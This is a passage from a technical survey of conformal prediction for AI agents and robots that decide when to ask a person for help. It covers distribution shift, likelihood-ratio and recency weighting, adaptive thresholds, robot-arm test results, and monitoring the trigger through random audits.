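Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a conversation in which both sides revise their lists, in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. They tested it in simulated medical conversations and with people solving picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the two limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. For questions about what the user intends, only the part of the method that adds options is useful, because the model should not remove something the user has just asked for.

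Halting is appropriate when no available person is likely to know the answer, or when the agent can't wait for a reply and acting wrongly would do more damage than not acting. A robot that is unsure whether a bowl is metal can leave it on the counter. Halting may take the person more effort than answering a question, because they have to notice that the task is unfinished and work out what the agent has already done. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one should therefore report both facts when it stops.

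## When conditions differ from the calibration data

A conformal threshold keeps its guarantee only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. For an agent in daily use, several ordinary events can end this:

- The surroundings change. A robot moves to another kitchen, or the household buys bowls that its detector has never seen.
- The users change. A new user may ask for different things, or mean something else by "the usual mug".
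- The developer rewrites the prompt, or the provider updates the model. The requests stay the same but the scores change.
- The agent affects later cases. A robot that puts every bowl in the top cupboard changes the scene it will face tomorrow, and a user who keeps having to say which bowl they meant may start naming it at once.

Coverage can fall when the mix of requests changes, even if the robot handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose 80% of the calibration requests are easy, with 97.5% coverage, and 20% are hard, with 60% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 90%. If the robot then moves to a household where half the requests are hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 79%. The failure rate more than doubles, from 10% to about 21%, with the same model and threshold. In a household with only 5% hard requests, coverage would rise to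 about 96%, and the robot would ask for help more often than it needed to.

A separate threshold for each kind of request would have prevented the fall, provided that requests within each kind stayed the same.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on this loss. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For ordinary conformal prediction with *N* calibration cases,

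coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_N) / (*N* + 1).

The nonconformity scores are listed in order, with the new case last. *d*ᵢ is the distance between the distributions of this list before and after the new case is swapped with calibration case *i*. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every *d*ᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

When the cases are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most 2*D* − *D*², where *D* is the distance between the distributions of calibration case *i* and the new case. In the kitchen example, the share of hard requests rises from 20% to 50%, so *D* is 0.30 if nothing else changes. The loss is then at most 51 percentage points.

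For a single change between calibration and use, a simpler argument in the same paper gives a tighter limit. Coverage is an event, so its probability can change by at most *D*, or 30 points. The actual loss was 11 points. Coverage would fall by the full 30 points only if the robot succeeded on every easy request and failed on every hard one.

The distance between the scores also matters more than the distance between the full cases. If the new kitchen has different wall tiles, every camera image will differ from the calibration images. But if the tiles don't affect the model's probabilities, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage doesn't change.

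Developers rarely know the distance between the calibration data and the new cases. To estimate it from scores, they need new cases with the correct option marked, and if they had enough of those, they could recalibrate instead. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could tell from the available data if coverage is likely to hold. Their bound also doesn't determine whether coverage will rise or fall. If the new cases don't resemble the old ones at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

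### Giving recent cases more weight

A developer who can't measure a shift may still know that last week's requests resemble today's more than last year's do. Barber and colleagues use this knowledge to give each calibration case a fixed weight, such as ρ for the most recent case, ρ² for the one before it, and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1. The new case gets a weight of 1 and is treated as having an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score for which cases with that score or lower make up at least 1 − ε of the total weight.

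Each distance *d*ᵢ then contributes to the bound in proportion to its weight, so old cases with large distances add less to it. If the distribution drifts by at most *d* per case, the loss is at most 2*d*/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and a drift of 0.0001 per case, that is 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρ^*k* once the developer has *k* labelled cases from the new conditions. With ρ = 0.99, that is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

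Giving older cases less weight shrinks the effective calibration set. With ρ = 0.99, all past cases together count for no more than 99 full-weight cases. With ρ = 0.95 the limit is 19, so the agent would have to ask every time if the user wanted a failure rate below 5%.

The paper tests the method on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes. With ρ = 0.99, coverage was 89.0% and the intervals were about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the data, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, which confirms that change over time had caused the shortfall.

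Fixed weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage if the cases turn out to be exchangeable. But the method needs a steady supply of recent labelled cases, which an agent gets only when someone answers its questions or checks its work.

### Reweighting for a known change in requests

If the developer knows how the mix of requests has changed, the weights can correct for it directly. In the method of Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, the weight of a request *x* is a likelihood ratio:

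*w*(*x*) = (probability of *x* in use) / (probability of *x* in calibration).

Calibration case *i* then gets the share

*w*(*x*ᵢ) / (*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*_N) + *w*(*x*)),

where *x* is the new request. The new request's own share again counts as an infinite score, and the threshold is the weighted equivalent of the usual one.

In the kitchen example, an easy request has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a hard one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each hard calibration case therefore counts four times as much as an easy one, and coverage returns to at least 90% in the new household.

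Weighting old requests works only if the right answers to a given request have the same distribution as before. If a new user means a different mug by "the usual mug", the same wording has a different right answer, and no weighting can correct for that.

The developer also has to know the ratio or estimate it well. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration requests from requests received in deployment. If the classifier assigns a request probability *p* of coming from deployment, its estimated weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). The new requests don't need labeled answers, so an agent's ordinary logs are enough.

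They tested this on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and an artificial shift. Coverage averaged 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored it to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. The inputs had only five dimensions. Camera images and written instructions have far more, which makes the ratios much harder to estimate. Weighting by the kind of request avoids this problem if requests within each kind have stayed the same.

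Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the kitchen's calibration set has 320 easy cases and 80 hard ones, the 400 cases count as about 256 effective cases.

The robot asks much more often about requests that were rare in calibration. Suppose only 4 of the 400 cases were hard, matching a 1% share in the old household, and half the requests are hard now. A hard request then has a weight of 50, which is 50/450, or 11%, of the total weight. That exceeds the allowed 10% failure rate, so the threshold is infinite and the robot asks about every hard request.

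Likelihood-ratio weighting also assumes that the calibration cases don't affect the new distribution. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses feedback covariate shift, in which new inputs depend on data collected earlier. An agent can cause this kind of shift because its calibration data determine its threshold, which affects what it does to its surroundings.

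### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, take a more cautious approach. The developer chooses the largest shift to allow for, and the method enlarges the prediction sets so that coverage holds, almost exactly, for any distribution within that distance of the calibration one. The correction is simple when the distance is total variation, as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) shows for a related use of the method. If *r* is the largest distance, the developer calibrates at a failure rate of

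ε − *r*.

With 400 cases, a target failure rate of 10% and *r* = 5%, the threshold is the 381st smallest score instead of the 361st. More options pass, so the agent asks more often. If *r* is as large as the target, the agent has to ask every time.

That would happen in the kitchen example. The new mix of requests lowered coverage by 11 points, so any *r* large enough to allow for it exceeds the 10% target. Reweighting could handle the same shift with a finite threshold because it uses the fact that only the mix has changed, whereas the robust method allows for every change of that size. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that the robust method doesn't distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers. It proposes treating the two separately to get smaller prediction sets.

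The developer still has to choose *r*. Cauchois and colleagues provide ways to estimate how much future data will shift, but the actual shift could be larger than the estimate.

### Moving the threshold after each error

A shift may be sudden, large and of unknown form. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that corrections based on a limited departure from exchangeability no longer help in that case, and points to an online method with a weaker guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the failure rate used for calibration move. Call this working rate *a*. It can start at the target ε, and after each decision the program updates it:

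new *a* = *a* + γ(ε − *m*),

where *m* is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct option and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and the step size of 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers *a* by 0.45 percentage points and makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.05 points.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the cases arise. If *a* falls below 0, the set contains every option, so it can't miss and *a* rises again. If *a* goes above 1, the set is empty, which counts as a miss, so *a* falls. The updates therefore have to nearly cancel out over time, which forces the share of misses towards ε. After *T* decisions, it differs from ε by at most

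(max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + γ) / (γ*T*),

where *a*₁ is the starting rate. With the settings above, this limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

A step size of 0.05 would lower the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 decisions, but the trigger would become erratic. Three misses in a row would take *a* from 10% to below zero, and the agent would have to ask about at least the next seven requests.

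The guarantee applies to the long-run average failure rate, not to the next decision. Suppose the agent's sets contain the right option for all 900 requests made during the day and for none of the 100 made at night. The average failure rate is exactly the promised 10%, even though the agent fails all night. With a step size of 0.005, the working rate would rise from 10% to 55% during the day and fall back to 10% overnight.

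Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of daily volatility for twelve stocks. They show results for four, chosen because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

A stock forecast can be checked the next day, but an agent usually learns the right option only when it asks. If it acts alone and nobody complains, *m* could be either 0 or 1. Counting silence as success would raise *a* after every unchecked action, leading to smaller sets, fewer questions and fewer chances to notice an error. The support-seeking algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues asks some questions at random for a similar reason.

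### A robot arm in familiar and new conditions

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested how conformal and learned triggers perform when conditions change. The tests used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by π0-FAST, one of the models in the R2-VLA tests. At each step, the model outputs tokens encoding a short movement, and the trigger determines whether the robot carries it out or asks for help.

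The conformal trigger reduces the uncertainty in each string to one number and compares it with a threshold. Karli and colleagues calibrated this threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The learned trigger is a small neural network that reads four uncertainty measures for each token in order. An annotator had marked each step of the recorded runs as needing help if the movement did not advance the task.

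The familiar conditions covered 160 runs of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. Another 469 runs had the objects in new positions or used objects the robot had not seen. The table shows results for the conformal trigger that used entropy and the learned trigger trained on step labels. In the mixed rows, the researchers pooled both sets of runs for training, calibration and testing.

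| Trigger | Conditions | Missed help, of steps that needed it | Needed, of questions asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Familiar | 18.2% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Conformal | New | 25.2% | 45.1% | 49.9% |
| Conformal | Mixed | 19.9% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| Learned | Familiar | 21.6% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Learned | New | 57.3% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| Learned | Mixed | 30.5% | 77.7% | 80.2% |

The conformal trigger stayed within its 20% limit in conditions like those in its calibration data but exceeded it in new ones, as the theory suggests it would. It met the limit again when the calibration data included the new conditions.

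But the figures imply that it did so by asking at about 69% of steps in familiar conditions and 71% in new ones. A robot that asked at random at 71% of steps would miss 29% of those that needed help, so the conformal trigger's 25% miss rate was only slightly better than chance.

The learned trigger was more accurate in all three tests, but in new conditions it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. A user who mainly wants to avoid such misses might therefore prefer the conformal trigger in those conditions, despite its many needless questions.

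The learned trigger also had a richer signal, so the comparison doesn't show that learning is better than conformal calibration. A developer could combine the two by calibrating a threshold on the network's output, as R2-VLA does with its learned score.

A further test applied the learned trigger to a different copy of π0-FAST, one trained on simulated tasks. The test did not include a conformal method for comparison, and it scored the triggers on whole runs. The trigger trained only on the familiar kitchen runs detected 39% of the failed runs. Adding the 469 varied runs to its training data raised this to 72%, so varied training data may help even when the new conditions are quite different.

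### Planning when the surroundings shift

A planner can also adjust its threshold before any errors occur if it can measure what has changed. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated vehicle that shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The planner uses conformal prediction to put a safety margin around each obstacle's predicted path, with a target of 90% coverage, and never asks a person.

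The vehicle first watches the obstacles briefly and measures their average sideways speed. A generative model, trained on data from several environments, then produces synthetic prediction errors for that speed. The planner computes a conformal threshold from these errors and adds an allowance *r* for the difference between synthetic and real ones. The distance here measures how far individual scores can move, so the correction is

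new threshold = old threshold + *r*.

The same correction would work for a robot planner's lettered options. If every score could rise by up to 0.05, the kitchen example's threshold of 0.82 would become 0.87, and the robot would keep options with a probability of at least 0.13 instead of 0.18.

Rahaman and colleagues compared four planners in ten environments with progressively larger shifts. When each planner planned only once, at the start, the one with a fixed calibration set often broke the safety rule. A planner that used synthetic errors without the allowance also broke it in some runs. The other two planners, which included the allowance, kept 90% coverage and almost perfect safety in every environment. When the planners could update their plans as they went, collisions became rarer even where coverage was poor.

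This evidence comes from a narrow kind of shift, in which the obstacles' destinations moved sideways in small, regular steps. The generative model was trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five fell between them. Estimating the allowance also requires data. Rahaman and colleagues use a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, data from the most similar conditions they have seen. They leave for future work the shifts that a planner causes when others react to it.

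For a robot that asks questions, a developer might also count the similar objects on the counter and keep calibration cases for different numbers of them. Someone would have to know which measurement matters.

### Monitoring the trigger in use

None of these corrections detects every change, so a developer also needs to check the trigger while it is running. A basic procedure has three parts:

1. Record the help rate and the average size of the prediction set, and compare them with their values on the calibration cases.
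2. Choose some of the agent's unassisted actions at random and have a person check them.
3. Recalibrate after every change to the model or the prompt, and whenever the other two checks suggest that conditions have changed.

The help rate and set size are easy to record, and a sudden rise in either usually means that the requests or the scores have changed. Small changes are normal. With 200 requests a week and a help rate of 30%, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

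A model can make more confident errors without its prediction sets growing or the robot asking for help more often. Suppose a robot handles 100 requests a week. It asks for help with 30 and acts alone on the other 70, getting 2 of those wrong. The household then replaces a plastic bowl with a metal one of the same colour, and the detector still labels it as plastic. The model is as confident as before, so the prediction set still contains one option and the robot still asks for help with 30 requests. But it now gets 9 of the other 70 wrong.

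The learned trigger tested by Karli and colleagues had a similar problem. The published figures imply that the share of steps that needed help rose from about 27% in familiar conditions to 43% in new ones, while the trigger's help rate went from about 27% to 25%, so monitoring the help rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

Random checks can find these errors. If a person checks 10 of the robot's 70 unassisted actions in the week after the bowl changes, the sample has a 77% chance of including at least one of the 9 errors.

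Larger audits can support a claim about the failure rate. If the agent failed in 5% of its unassisted actions, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Finding none therefore supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, provided that conditions stay the same during the audit. To support a rate below 1% at the same confidence, the audit would need 299 actions without a failure.

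A good agent can easily fail such an audit. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would complete 59 actions without a failure only 30% of the time. An audit of 93 actions can allow one failure and still support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. The developer has to choose the number of actions and the number of allowed failures beforehand, because extending an audit after each failure gives a bad agent more chances to pass.

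The work needed to recalibrate depends on what changed. After an update to the model or prompt, the old requests and their correct answers are usually still valid, so the developer can run the new version on them and compute a new threshold. If the model also writes the options, as in KnowNo, someone has to mark which of the new options are correct. A system that calibrates on complete runs needs new runs, as R2-VLA does after each round of corrections.

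If the surroundings or users have changed, the developer needs new labelled cases. The safest way to collect them is to have the agent ask a human about every request for a while. Using only the requests that set off the trigger gives a skewed sample, because it leaves out those on which the agent was confidently wrong.

Random audits can fill this gap without interrupting the user every time. Suppose the agent asks about 300 of 1,000 requests, and a person checks a random tenth of the other 700. Each of the 70 checked actions represents ten actions, so it gets a weight of 10 in the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, while each answered question gets a weight of 1. By their rule of thumb, these 370 labelled cases are equivalent to about 137 equally weighted ones, which is enough for a 10% target but leaves the threshold fairly uncertain.
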